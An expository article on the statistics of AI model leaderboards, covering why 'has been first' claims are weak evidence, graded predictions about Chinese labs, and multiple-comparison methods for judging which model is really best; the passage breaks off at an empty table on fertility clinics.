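Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 came out 2.2, 3.9 and 3.8 points below Epoch AI's trend, and then Fable 5 came out 0.5 above it. If τ is half of σ, g is 0.39, and starting from the average of the three Opus models, Fable 5 raises the estimate for Anthropic from −3.3 to −1.8. Anthropic had the top model, but on this estimate its typical release was still behind the trend. Its next Opus model, released in July, was 2.1 points below the extended trend, much closer to the estimate than to Fable 5's result. However, Fable and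 Opus are separate product lines. Fable models may be stronger, in which case an estimate that mixes the two would understate Anthropic's best work.

A sports team that would win 55% of its games against an opponent loses a best-of-seven series to it 39% of the time. One team can therefore be the best throughout even if the champion changes every year. On Arena, a 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 35 points, five times the gap between first and second place in November 2026.

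## What "has been first" does and does not show

A developer permanently meets the ever-first criterion once one of its models takes first place, so the list of leaders never gets shorter. According to Smith, most models that have led Arena fall out of the top ten in around seven months, but their developers stay on the list.

How fast the list grows depends on how often someone looks at the board. If a developer has a chance p of being first at each look, and the looks are independent, its chance of having been first at least once in T looks is

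```
P(ever first) = 1 − (1 − p)^T
```

Suppose five developers are equally good, so each has a 1 in 5 chance of being first every month. After 12 months, each has a 93% chance of having been first at least once, and there is a 68% chance that all five have. A developer that is usually behind, with a 5% chance of being first each month, still has a 71% chance of being first at least once within two years.

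A place on the list therefore means less the longer the period is. The table compares a developer that has a 20% chance of leading at each look with one that has a 5% chance:

| Monthly looks | 20% developer has been first | 5% developer has been first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 12 | 93% | 46% |
| 24 | 99.5% | 71% |
| 60 | almost 100% | 95% |

After one look at the leaderboard, the stronger developer is four times as likely as the weaker one to be on the list of developers that have been first. After two years it is only 1.4 times as likely, and after five years the two are almost equally likely to be on it. Absence from the list becomes more informative over time. After two years, the stronger developer has a 0.5% chance of never having led, and the weaker one has a 29% chance.

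### When the looks are not independent

The model that led in March often still leads in April, so twelve monthly looks contain less than twelve looks' worth of luck. Suppose there are k equally good developers, and the lead passes from one developer to another c times a year, at random moments, with each of the others equally likely to take it. Then

```
P(ever first within t years) = 1 − (1 − 1/k) × e^(−c × t / (k − 1))
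```

The factor 1 − 1/k is the chance that the developer isn't first at the start, and the exponential is the chance that it never takes the lead afterwards.

Arena's leading models have lasted about 35 days on average, so the leading model changes 10.4 times a year. If each new leader is equally likely to come from any of five developers, four in five of those changes would also move the lead to a different developer, so c is 8.3 a year. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the lead passed between developers five times in the 719 days to 1 September 2026, so c is 2.54 a year.

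| How the lead moves | Chance that each of five equal developers qualifies within a year |
|---|---|
| A fresh draw every month | 93% |
| At Arena's pace | 90% |
| At the Epoch index's pace | 58% |
| It never moves | 20% |

At the rate the lead changes on the Epoch index, twelve monthly checks give about as much information as four independent ones. A weaker developer that is first 5% of the time, and stays first for three months on average, has a 37% chance of being first at least once in two years, compared with 71% if monthly results were independent. Persistence slows the growth of the list of developers that have been first, but no developer ever leaves the list.

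On a board that keeps old votes, consecutive looks share most of their data. Take two equally good models that start collecting votes on the same day, in monthly batches of equal size. The chance that one of them is behind at every one of n monthly looks is

```
P(never ahead) = C(2n, n) / 4^n ≈ 1 / √(π × n)
```

C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. For 12 looks, each model has a 16% chance of never having been ahead, so it has an 84% chance of having been ahead at least once. If every look used only fresh votes, the chance of having been ahead at least once would be 99.98%.

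### Repeated looks at a trial

Medical researchers face the same problem when they check the results of a trial before it ends. If a drug has no effect, a single test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time. But if the researchers test again after each batch of patients and announce a success at the first significant result, their criterion has become "ever significant", and false positives pile up:

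| Equally spaced looks | False positives, all earlier patients kept | False positives, new patients at each look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |

Trial designers deal with this by fixing the number of looks at the data in advance and requiring stronger evidence at each one. With five looks, a significance cutoff of about 1.6% at each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The ever-first criterion has neither safeguard, because any lead counts, however small, and nobody fixes the number of looks.

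### How many records chance produces

On a board with fixed scores, each new leader sets a record, meaning a score above all earlier ones. If n equally good models join one at a time, the expected number of records is

```
1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577
```

Chance alone would produce an average of 5.6 leaders among 149 models, the size of one version of the Epoch index, with a standard deviation of about 2. The index actually had 18 leaders between March 2023 and June 2026.

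The same theory shows how much the identity of the leaders can depend on who arrived first. Suppose five equally good developers take turns adding models to an empty board until each has added four. The first developer leads automatically, because its first model has no competition. The chances of ever having led are then

| Order of arrival | Chance of having been first |
|---|---|
| First developer | 100% |
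| Second | 63% |
| Third | 49% |
| Fourth | 41% |
| Fifth | 36% |

On average, about three of the five developers make the list. The list is longer if models improve over time. In the earlier example of five equal developers on a rising index, each new model had about a 41% chance of taking first place. A developer that releases four models a year would have roughly an 88% chance of having led within the year, whatever its place in the release order. The length of an ever-first list therefore depends heavily on how quickly the field is improving, even when the developers are equally good.

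### More boards, more chances

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^T applies to boards as well as to months. Arena counts 10 arenas and dozens of categories in the release of its full leaderboard history. Four of the arenas (text, images, search and documents) also have a version with "style control", an adjustment meant to remove the effect of an answer's length and formatting on the votes.

A company that makes language models could reasonably enter those four arenas and the web development one, which makes nine tables. If it had a 5% chance of being first on each, and the tables were independent, it would have a 37% chance of leading at least one on any given day. The two versions of a table use the same votes, so five independent tables may be a fairer count, which lowers the chance to 23%.

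Style control can change a model's rank a lot. In an April 2025 copy of Arena's table on Hugging Face, a site that hosts data and models, the "thinking" version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks 18th without the adjustment and 6th with it. Someone looking for a first place can check both rankings, which gives them two chances to find one.

The number of boards also keeps rising, and each new one has a leader from its first day. In 2026, Arena opened its Agent Arena in June, a board for complete web applications in July, and an Alignment Index, which measures how reliably agents behave, in October. Developers also enter the same model at several settings, as when Claude Opus 5 joined the text board in July at both "high" and "max".

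### A bet on any first place

Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, runs two kinds of market on Arena's rankings. In *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?*, a company qualifies if one of its models reaches first place before the deadline, even briefly or in a tie. *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* has a single winner, based on the rankings at noon Eastern time on 31 December. If models share a rank, the one with the higher score wins, including decimals that Arena doesn't display, and if the scores are still equal, the company whose name comes first alphabetically wins.

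The two rules can give different answers on the same day. The four-way tie on LMArena's text board in October 2025 would have qualified Google, Anthropic and OpenAI under the ever-first rule, but only Google would have won under the single-date rule, because its model had the highest score. Arena's later switch to ranks without ties made the ever-first bet harder to win for every company except the one with the highest score.

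In May 2026, the ever-first market priced Google at 77%, OpenAI at 41% and xAI at 21%. These prices can add up to 139% because more than one company can qualify, and the total means that traders expected about 1.4 of the three to do so. In a market with a single winner, a total above 100% would be a pricing mistake. Few people were trading, so the prices are rough estimates at best.

If five equal developers traded the lead at Arena's usual pace, each would have about a 76% chance of holding first place at some point in the seven months to the end of December. Google's price of 77%, taken alone, is therefore about what one of five equals would have, and it is not the chance that Google had the best model. Traders did think Google was ahead of the others, as the lower prices for OpenAI and xAI show.

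### The prediction about a Chinese lab

Each year the State of AI Report, a review of the field led by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes about ten predictions and grades them a year later. The 2025 edition predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-dominated frontier "on a major leaderboard", with LMArena and the testing company Artificial Analysis as examples. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) summarized this prediction as "A Chinese lab tops a global leaderboard."

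In July 2026, before the grading, State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* specified that a first place would count only if it covered broad capability, lasted through routine updates and was strong enough to change practitioners' views. A "narrow subtask win" would not count.

That month, Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place on Arena's front-end web development board (which Arena has called both WebDev and Frontend Code). Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models* lists the scores on 16 July as 1,679 for Kimi K3, 1,631 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3's 48-point lead, which gives it an expected win rate of 57% against Claude Fable 5, was much bigger than the leads at the top of the text board in November.

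K3 did less well on broader boards:

| Board | K3's place | K3's score | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end code, 16 July | 1st | 1,679 | 1,679 |
| Arena, coding category, late July | 8th | 1,530 | not given |
| Arena, text overall, late July | 11th | 1,485 | 1,508 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3rd | 57 | not given |
| Arena, text overall, mid-October | 16th | 1,488 | 1,525 |

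The late July figures come from 0dev's *Kimi K3 Leads Front-End Development as Claude Dominates Arena AI Rankings* (2026), and the Artificial Analysis result comes from *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The October row comes from a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜*. K3 is still the highest-ranked Chinese model in that report.

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (October 2026) graded the prediction a "Hit" based on the web development board, noting that this was "not overall or sustained model supremacy".

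The grade is defensible on the original wording, since the prediction named LMArena and the web development board is one of its boards. By the July standard, it should have been a miss, or at most a partial. The overview of the same report, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), describes a race between three American labs, with Anthropic first on the Artificial Analysis index and Google first on Arena "for now". So no Chinese lab led either overall ranking when the report recorded the hit.

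State of AI Report says that its predictions need a named event, a threshold and a deadline. This prediction had a deadline, but its threshold rested on the word "major", and it didn't specify how broad the lead had to be or how long it had to last. These omissions affect how hard the prediction was to meet. Suppose Chinese labs had a 3% chance each month of leading any particular board. If every monthly check of each board were independent, they would have a 31% chance of leading one board named in advance at least once in a year, and an 84% chance of leading at least one of five. Both figures would be lower if the checks overlapped, but the gap between them would remain large.

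An earlier grade raises a similar question about margins. The 2024 edition predicted that an open-source model would surpass OpenAI's o1 across a range of reasoning tests, and State of AI Report counts that as a hit because of three results from DeepSeek's R1:

| Test | R1 | o1 | R1's lead, in questions or tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions | 79.8% | 79.2% | 0.2 |
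| MATH-500 | 97.3% | 96.4% | 4.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.2% | 48.9% | 1.5 |

With one attempt per task, a lead must be at least six tasks to be significant, so none of these leads would be. R1 led on all three tests, but State of AI Report notes that o1 kept an advantage on others. The results are good evidence that R1 was about as good as o1 on this kind of test, but weak evidence that it was better.

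In *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Ji and Pedone took K3's first place as a hint that the gap between the United States and China could be closing faster than expected. On Arena's overall text board, which measures that gap more directly, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points in March 2026 and by 37 in mid-October.

### DeepSeek on Arena in early 2025

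Stanford HAI's 2026 report says that DeepSeek "briefly matched and surpassed" the top American systems on Arena by February 2025, but it lists DeepSeek's R1 at 1,400 and OpenAI's o1 at 1,405. The chapter's highlights say that the lead has changed several times between American and Chinese models since early 2025. However, the American model is ahead at both points for which the report gives a gap in that period, February 2025 and March 2026.

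In January 2025, the South China Morning Post reported that R1 was third on Chatbot Arena, behind two of Google's Gemini models and ahead of the o1 models. Around the same time, AI Code to Success reported in *How DeepSeek‑R1 Is Challenging OpenAI’s o1 and Shaping the AI Landscape* that R1 scored 1,357 and o1 scored 1,352, and that the two tied for first when Arena applied style control.

R1 matched the top American model on one version of the board, where the ranking rule at the time let models with overlapping intervals share a place. On the other version it scored higher than o1, but two American models were ahead of it. Neither result puts R1 above all the American systems. It may still have led the style-controlled table for a few days between the dates these reports cover, which anyone could check in Arena's published history.

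The size of the gap also depends on the version of the table. Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance* reports that Stanford's 2025 edition put the American lead in February 2025 at 23 points, compared with the 5 points in the 2026 edition. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* gives the best closed model a 1.70% lead over the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download). This is probably the same gap, since R1 was the highest-ranked open model and 23 points is 1.7% of about 1,360.

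Style control probably explains most of the difference between the editions. The 2026 edition reports using it. In the April 2025 table without style control, R1 has 1,359 points, 21 behind two Gemini 2.0 models with 1,380 each, a gap close to the older figure. R1 also ranks 9th there, ahead of o1 in 10th, whereas with style control o1 ranks 6th and R1 7th.

In the April table, the 95% intervals are ±6 points for R1 and ±4 for o1. If February's intervals were about the same and the errors were unrelated, the standard error of the difference was 3.7 points, and two equally good models would show a gap of 5 points or more about 17% of the time. On the adjusted board, the data support a near-tie between R1 and o1, which roughly fits the word "matched". Stanford HAI doesn't report a lead that would justify "surpassed".

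### Four criteria on one index

The index data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026 allow a direct comparison of ever-first with the alternatives. The period starts on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead:

| Criterion | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First on 1 September 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| Ever first in the period | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share of days in first place | 83% | 5% | 12% |
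| First on 1 September by more than the error | No | No | No |

Ever-first is the only one of the four measures that ties all the developers at the top. It counts Google DeepMind's 39 days in first place the same as OpenAI's 596.

Whether a developer "has been first" can also depend on which data file is used. In Epoch AI's other file, where GPT-5.5 Pro stays ahead of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic drops off the list of developers that have been first. Its share of days in first place also falls, from 12% to zero, but a reader who saw 12% would already know that Anthropic had led only for a short period.

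Which developers count as having been first depends on the start date as well as the scores. A list that starts on 1 January 2026 includes OpenAI and Anthropic but leaves out Google DeepMind, which last held first place in December 2025. A list with a moving window, such as the past 12 months, can also lose members. Google DeepMind would still be on a 12-month list on 1 September 2026, but would drop off in December unless it had led again.

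A minimum duration or margin also changes which developers count as having been first. Requiring 30 consecutive days in first place would exclude Google DeepMind, whose two leads lasted 16 and 23 days. Requiring a new leader to score above the previous leader's 90% interval would exclude Anthropic, because Claude Fable 5 scored inside GPT-5.5 Pro's interval. OpenAI would meet both requirements with o1, which led for 98 days and scored more than 4 points above the top of o1-mini's interval. At the time, every rival model scored below o1-mini.

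Share of days is also an imperfect measure, because a developer's time in first place depends on when its rivals release models. The snapshot is the least stable of the four measures. For example, a new OpenAI model took first place from Claude Fable 5 within days of 1 September.

### When ever-first is the right question

Some questions are about whether something has happened at least once. Examples are a bet that a developer will reach first place at least once, the claim that K3 was the first Chinese model to lead Arena's front-end board, and the question of whether a Chinese lab was able to build a model that led the field in front-end coding. K3 led in July 2026 by a margin much larger than the usual gap at the top. This showed that a Chinese lab could build such a model, which remains true whichever model leads the board next.

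The criterion also suits abilities that nobody can take back. If a regulator wants to know whether any downloadable model has reached a dangerous level of skill, the best result so far is the relevant one, because people will still have copies of that model after newer ones overtake it. A model that reaches that level once in many attempts may have been lucky and have a true score below it, but a regulator may prefer a false alarm to a missed danger.

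Someone choosing a model to use this month has little reason to care who led last year. Current scores and the size of the gaps between them matter more.

Never having been first can also be useful evidence, often more useful than having been first once. State of AI Report found in July 2026 that no Chinese model had yet reached first place on Arena's overall text board. If Chinese developers had been as likely as American ones to produce each new leader, their chance of going a whole year without leading, at Arena's pace of change, would be about 0.3%. If they produced only one leader in five, the chance would be about 10%. Their absence from first place is therefore strong evidence against an equal share of the lead, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

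## Testing whether the first-placed model is really the best

The model in first place has the highest measured score, but it is the best only if it also has the highest true score. On a board of nine models, saying that the leader is the best therefore combines eight claims, that it is better than each of the other models. The leader is also identified from the scores rather than chosen before the test, so it always appears to be ahead.

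### A lead that the scores picked out

If two models are equally good, one of them will still come first by chance. A one-sided test looks only for a lead in one direction, and its 5% cutoff is 1.64 standard errors. If that direction is chosen after seeing which model came first, the test will find a "significant" lead 10% of the time, because either model could have come first. The usual two-sided cutoff of 1.96 standard errors brings the error rate back to 5%.

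Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, prove that under mild conditions an ordinary two-sided test of first place against second is a valid test of whether the first-placed model is the best. The cutoff doesn't need to be stricter when there are more rivals, because a lucky model has to beat all its equals at once. If three equally good models have equally precise scores, one of them will lead both others by more than 1.96 standard errors of the difference only about 1.4% of the time. With ten such models, it happens about 0.1% of the time. The false-positive rate is highest, at 5%, when two equal models are far ahead of the rest.

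When some scores are noisier than others, the runner-up may not be the hardest rival to rule out as the best model. Suppose an Arena model leads with 1,520 points and a standard error of 3. The second model has 1,512 points and a standard error of 2, and the third, which is new, has 1,505 points and a standard error of 10. The ordinary p-value for the leader is about 0.03 against the second model but 0.15 against the third. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (2025) therefore tests the leader against every rival, adjusts for the leader having been picked because it scored highest, and uses the largest p-value.

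Gemini 4 Argon's narrow lead over GPT-6 Astra on Humanity's Sixth Sense would fail a test of this kind.

### Correcting for every pair

Besides asking whether the leader is the best, readers of a leaderboard usually compare other models, such as second with fifth or one developer's model with another's. A board with N models has N × (N − 1)/2 pairs, so nine models make 36. If all nine are equally good and someone tests every pair at the 5% level, the chance of finding at least one false lead, called the family-wise error rate, is about 57%.

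The chance of at least one false lead would be 84% if the 36 tests were independent, but tests that share a model tend to produce false leads together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports a simulation of four equal models answering the same 400 questions. Uncorrected tests of the six pairs gave at least one false lead 19% of the time, whereas the rate for independent tests would be 26%.

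There are several ways to correct for this. In the invented example below, models A, B, C and D score 62%, 59%, 57% and 53% on the same tasks, and a paired test gives a p-value for each gap. The rows are in order of p-value, and a gap counts as significant under a method if its p-value meets that method's rule:

| Pair | Gap in points | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | False-discovery cutoff |
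|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 9 | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| B and D | 6 | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| A and C | 5 | 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| C and D | 4 | 0.032 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| A and B | 3 | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| B and C | 2 | 0.200 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Significant gaps | | 5 without correction | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, here 0.05/6 = 0.0083. The chance of at least one false positive (the family-wise error rate) can't exceed the sum of the tests' separate chances, so it stays at or below 5% however the tests are related. Only the gap between A and D is significant at that threshold.

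Holm's method starts with the same cutoff as Bonferroni for the smallest p-value. Once the pair A and D has passed, at most five pairs can still be equal, so the next cutoff is 0.05/5, then 0.05/4, and so on. The method stops at the first pair that fails, which is C and D. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never finds fewer gaps.

Papers often report Holm's results as adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. As *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) explains, the smallest p-value is multiplied by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less than that, and so on, and no adjusted value may be lower than the one before it or higher than 1. Here the adjusted values are 0.006, 0.045, 0.048, 0.096, 0.096 and 0.200. The fifth would be 0.090, but it can't drop below the fourth.

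False-discovery control, usually by the Benjamini–Hochberg method, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false leads among the leads reported, so a long list may include a few false ones. The cutoff for the i-th smallest p-value is i × 0.05/6. The method finds the last row whose p-value is under its cutoff, here the one comparing C and D, and accepts that row and every row above it.

The difference between A and B is not significant under any of the three corrections. But if the only question is whether the leader is the best, and the conditions for Hung and Fithian's result hold, the uncorrected p-value of 0.045 is enough to conclude that it is. The results differ because the corrections control the error rate across all six pairwise comparisons, whereas Hung and Fithian's test controls it only for the claim that the leader is the best. Someone who searches all six pairs for leads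 to report needs one of the corrections.

Correcting for multiple comparisons changes some real results. Mandujano Reyes compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after either a Bonferroni or a Holm correction. One of those three narrowly missed significance under another reasonable statistical model, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a cutoff of 0.0033.

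On other leaderboards, almost all differences between models remain significant after correction. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, tested nine leading models on 160 accounting tasks and applied false-discovery control to the 36 pairs. Only two pairs, each adjacent in the ranking, were indistinguishable. The benchmark awards partial credit on about 14 criteria per task and averages three runs, so each task provides more information than it would in a pass-or-fail test.

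The same corrections work on leaderboards that use Bradley–Terry scores. *PerfArena* (2026) ranks 13 models by how efficient their code is. It refits its scores on 10,000 resampled data sets to get a standard error for each gap between two models' scores, then applies Holm's method to all 78 pairs.

### Nine models on MMLU

*evalci* applied Holm's method to a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU. The scores ranged from 69.4% for Meta's Llama 3 8B to 89.9% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three were not significant after correction for all 36 pairs:

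| Higher model | Lower model | Gap in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 405B | 1.8 | 0.0036 |
| Llama 3 405B | GPT-4 | 2.2 | 0.0036 |
| GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B | 1.5 | 0.0036 |
| Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 | 0.065 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Mixtral 8x22B | 5.7 | 0.0036 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.2 | 0.0036 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 0.065 |

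The three failures share one adjusted p-value because Holm's method doesn't let adjusted p-values decrease as the uncorrected ones increase. Applying the ordinary formula to the published scores gives uncorrected p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03 for these gaps, so all three would have passed without the correction.

Three is also an upper limit, because the models' answers to individual questions weren't public and the analysis had to treat the scores as if they came from separate tests. If the models' results had a correlation of 0.5, a paired test would give the top gap a p-value of about 0.002, and the gap would easily remain significant after the correction. Even without pairing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead is significant under Hung and Fithian's test, with a p-value of about 0.03.

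The evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the nine on these questions is therefore stronger than the corrected table suggests. A more serious problem is that the scores may not be comparable. The source table doesn't show whether the same people tested every model in the same way, and a difference in method could easily produce a gap of 0.8 points.

### Comparing each model with the best

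Testing all 36 pairs uses up much of the error allowance on comparisons between weak models. Jason Hsu's method, multiple comparisons with the best, compares each model only with the strongest of the others. *Partitioning for Confidence Sets, Confident Directions, and Decision Paths* (Finner, Tang and colleagues, 2020) explains why this needs a smaller correction. Of the nine statements "model 1 is the best", "model 2 is the best" and so on, only one can be true, so the tests can wrongly reject at most one, and no correction across the nine is necessary. The method still corrects for the eight comparisons involved in testing each statement.

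Hsu (1984), in *Constrained Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multiple Comparisons with the Best*, gives every model an interval for its distance from its strongest rival:

```
D_i = score of model i − highest score among the other models

lower end = min(0, D_i − d × s)
upper end = max(0, D_i + d × s)
```

Here s is the standard error of a difference between two models, which the basic formula assumes is the same for every pair. The multiplier d comes from a statistical table and depends on the number of models. At the 95% level it is about 2.06 for four models and 2.38 for nine. For the four invented models, a standard error of 2 points gives d × s = 4.1:

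| Model | Score | Distance from strongest rival | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | +3 | −1.1 to 7.1 |
| B | 59 | −3 | −7.1 to 1.1 |
| C | 57 | −5 | −9.1 to 0 |
| D | 53 | −9 | −13.1 to 0 |

If the upper end of a model's interval is zero, the data rule out that model as the best, which excludes C and D. A and B form the leading group, the models that the data cannot rule out as the best. If A had led by more than 4.1 points, the lower end of its interval would have been zero and A would have been alone in the group.

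If the nine MMLU models are treated as if they were scored on separate tests, d × s is about 0.9 points at the top of the table. GPT-4o trails Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.8 points and so stays in the leading group with it, while Llama 3 405B trails by 2.6 and drops out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' results, d × s would be about 0.6 points and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet would remain in the group.

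### Removing models one at a time

The model confidence set, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, developed for comparing economic forecasts, reaches a leading group by elimination. For a leaderboard, the input would be every model's result on every task and a rule for scoring those results. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Test whether all the remaining models could be equally good. One version of the test measures how far each model falls below the group's average, in standard errors, and uses a bootstrap to check whether the largest shortfall is bigger than chance would produce.
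2. If it is, remove the model with the largest shortfall and repeat the test on the rest.
3. Stop as soon as the remaining models could be equally good. Those models are the set.

Repeated testing doesn't increase the chance of a false positive here, as it usually would, because with enough data the procedure eliminates the weaker models first. A best model is at risk only once all the remaining models are equally good. The test at that point has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting their equality, and if it doesn't reject, the procedure stops.

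Each model also gets a p-value, the highest from any test up to and including the one that would remove it. In an example by Hansen and colleagues, the first three tests have p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.02. The third model removed gets 0.04, because the procedure reaches the third test only if it rejects the null hypothesis in the second. A 95% set contains every model with a p-value of at least 0.05.

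The 95% describes the procedure, which produces sets that contain the best model at least 95% of the time. A set of ten models doesn't mean that each has a 10% chance of being the best, or that the ten are equal. A set can be large because the test had too few tasks. It also covers only the models included in the comparison.

Hansen and colleagues simulated 100 models with 250 observations each and calculated 90% sets. The true scores were evenly spaced between the worst model and the best:

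| Distance from best to worst true score, in standard errors of one score | Average models left, uncorrelated errors | Average models left, correlation of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all equal) | 97 | 97 |
| 5 | 60 | 15 |
| 20 | 17 | 4 |
| 40 | 9 | 2 |

When there was a single best model, the set included it at least 97% of the time. Shared tasks also helped. When models tended to fail the same ones, the same amount of data left a much smaller set.

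### How large the leading group is on AI leaderboards

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, applied a method called multiple comparisons with the best to data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a Hugging Face ranking of downloadable models. The first-placed model was truly the best between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The method produces a set of models meant to include the best one with 95% confidence. These sets included it at least 95% of the time, but they contained between 8 and 35 models.

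The low success rates are less serious than they sound. If eight models are almost equally good, each will come first about one time in eight, so the winner will usually not be the best model, but it will be only slightly worse. The sets are more informative, since even the smallest contains eight models that the data could not rule out. These figures come from simulated data, where the true scores are known. A real leaderboard with a clear leader could have a much smaller set.

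Xu and colleagues found a group of similar size on a real leaderboard, SWE-bench Verified, where they used intervals for ranks and placed 13 of the 173 entries in the leading tier. Even a larger test doesn't always separate the models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, among the top ten models on the 12,032-question MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models were too small for the test to detect reliably.

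### If no two models are equal

The corrections protect against finding a difference between equal models, but critics can object that no two models are equal. Finner and colleagues quote the statistician John Tukey, who argued that any two treatments differ if measured precisely enough. On this view, we already know that two models differ before we test whether they are equal.

Tukey's own reply was to ask whether the data show which of the two models is better. If exact ties can't happen, the only possible error is to declare the worse model the winner. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows that when the two models' scores are equally precise, a one-sided test at the 5% level is enough to control this error. The leader then needs a lead of 1.64 standard errors instead of 1.96.

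Tukey's point also means that a gap that isn't significant is no evidence of a tie. *CADEngBench* (2026), a test of engineering design, compared eight models on several measures, and on one of them none of the 28 pairs differed significantly after Holm's correction. The paper attributes this to insufficient evidence and doesn't call the models equivalent. In the invented table, Holm's correction separates A from C, but not A from B or B from C. Treating the two unresolved gaps as ties would make A equal to C, which the data contradict. For this reason, *What Comes Next?* (2026), which compares 32 systems for generating stories, doesn't group systems into tied tiers by linking unresolved gaps.

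### What the corrections cost

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real leads harder to detect. With nine models, Bonferroni's correction for 36 pairs raises the cutoff from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.2. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a given lead, a test would need about twice as many tasks as it would without a correction. Comparing each model only with the best needs a cutoff of 2.38 and about a third more tasks. Testing only whether the leader is the best needs no extra tasks.

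The power lost to correction depends mostly on how close the models are. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) tested Holm's method on 395 models and 77,802 pairs whose order on the full MMLU test was known. The first p-value cutoff was below one in a million, but the method still confirmed 83% of the orderings using half the questions. Among the top twenty models, standard methods like it confirmed only 55–58% of the orderings even with every question. Most pairs on a large leaderboard are far enough apart to be confirmed after any correction, but readers care about the close pairs at the top.

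Researchers can also lose less statistical power to multiple-comparison corrections by deciding in advance which comparisons matter. A buyer choosing between two models needs one test, which requires no correction if the buyer picked the two before seeing their scores.

### When someone has to choose anyway

A company that needs one model has to choose, even if testing identifies only a leading group. When the scores are equally precise, the top scorer is still its best guess, whether or not the lead is statistically significant.

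The intervals show how far the chosen model could be behind the best one. The lower end of model A's interval is −1.1, so at the 95% level A is at most 1.1 points worse than the best of the four. A buyer who doesn't care about differences of 2 points can safely choose A without knowing whether it is the best. B could be up to 7.1 points behind, so a buyer would want a good reason to choose it, such as a much lower price.

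A test designer can set this tolerance beforehand. In a method the statistician Robert Bechhofer published in 1954, the designer picks the largest difference that doesn't matter and includes enough tasks to keep d × s from exceeding it. For nine models on a test about as hard as SWE-bench Verified, where s is 1.8 points with 500 tasks, the designer would need about 9,200 tasks to guarantee at the 95% level that the winner is within 1 point of the best.

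## Intervals for ranks and the probability of being best

A leading group shows which models could be first, but not where the other models stand. A rank interval gives the range of positions a model could hold, given the uncertainty in all the scores. For example, a model in fifth place might have an interval from second to twelfth. Statisticians began calculating such intervals in the 1990s, when newspapers were printing league tables of schools, hospitals and surgeons.

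### Surgeons and fertility clinics

In 1993, New York State published death rates after heart bypass operations for 87 named surgeons, adjusted for how ill their patients had been. *League tables and their limitations* (Goldstein and Spiegelhalter, 1996) analysed 17 of them. The adjusted rates ran from 1.0% to 5.5%, but each surgeon had done only a few hundred operations and had between 5 and 33 deaths. The rank intervals were so wide that only 5 of the 17 surgeons fell clearly into the top or bottom half.

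Goldstein and Spiegelhalter also shrank the rates toward their average, which brings the estimates closer together and makes their order less certain. After shrinkage, only two surgeons were clearly in the bottom half.

Other researchers had noticed that 46% of the New York surgeons moved from one half of the list to the other within a year, and blamed this on the way the list adjusted for how ill patients were. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter replied that any ranking of people who perform about equally well will show such movement.

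*Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* (Marshall and Spiegelhalter, 1998) gives intervals for the ranks of 52 British clinics. The clinics had carried out 25,730 treatments in total, 14.5% of which led to a live birth. The success rates of 18 clinics differed significantly from the national average, but the rank intervals placed only one clinic clearly in the bottom quarter and five clearly in the top quarter.

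| Clinic | Treatments | Place | What the rank interval supports |
|---|---|---|---|
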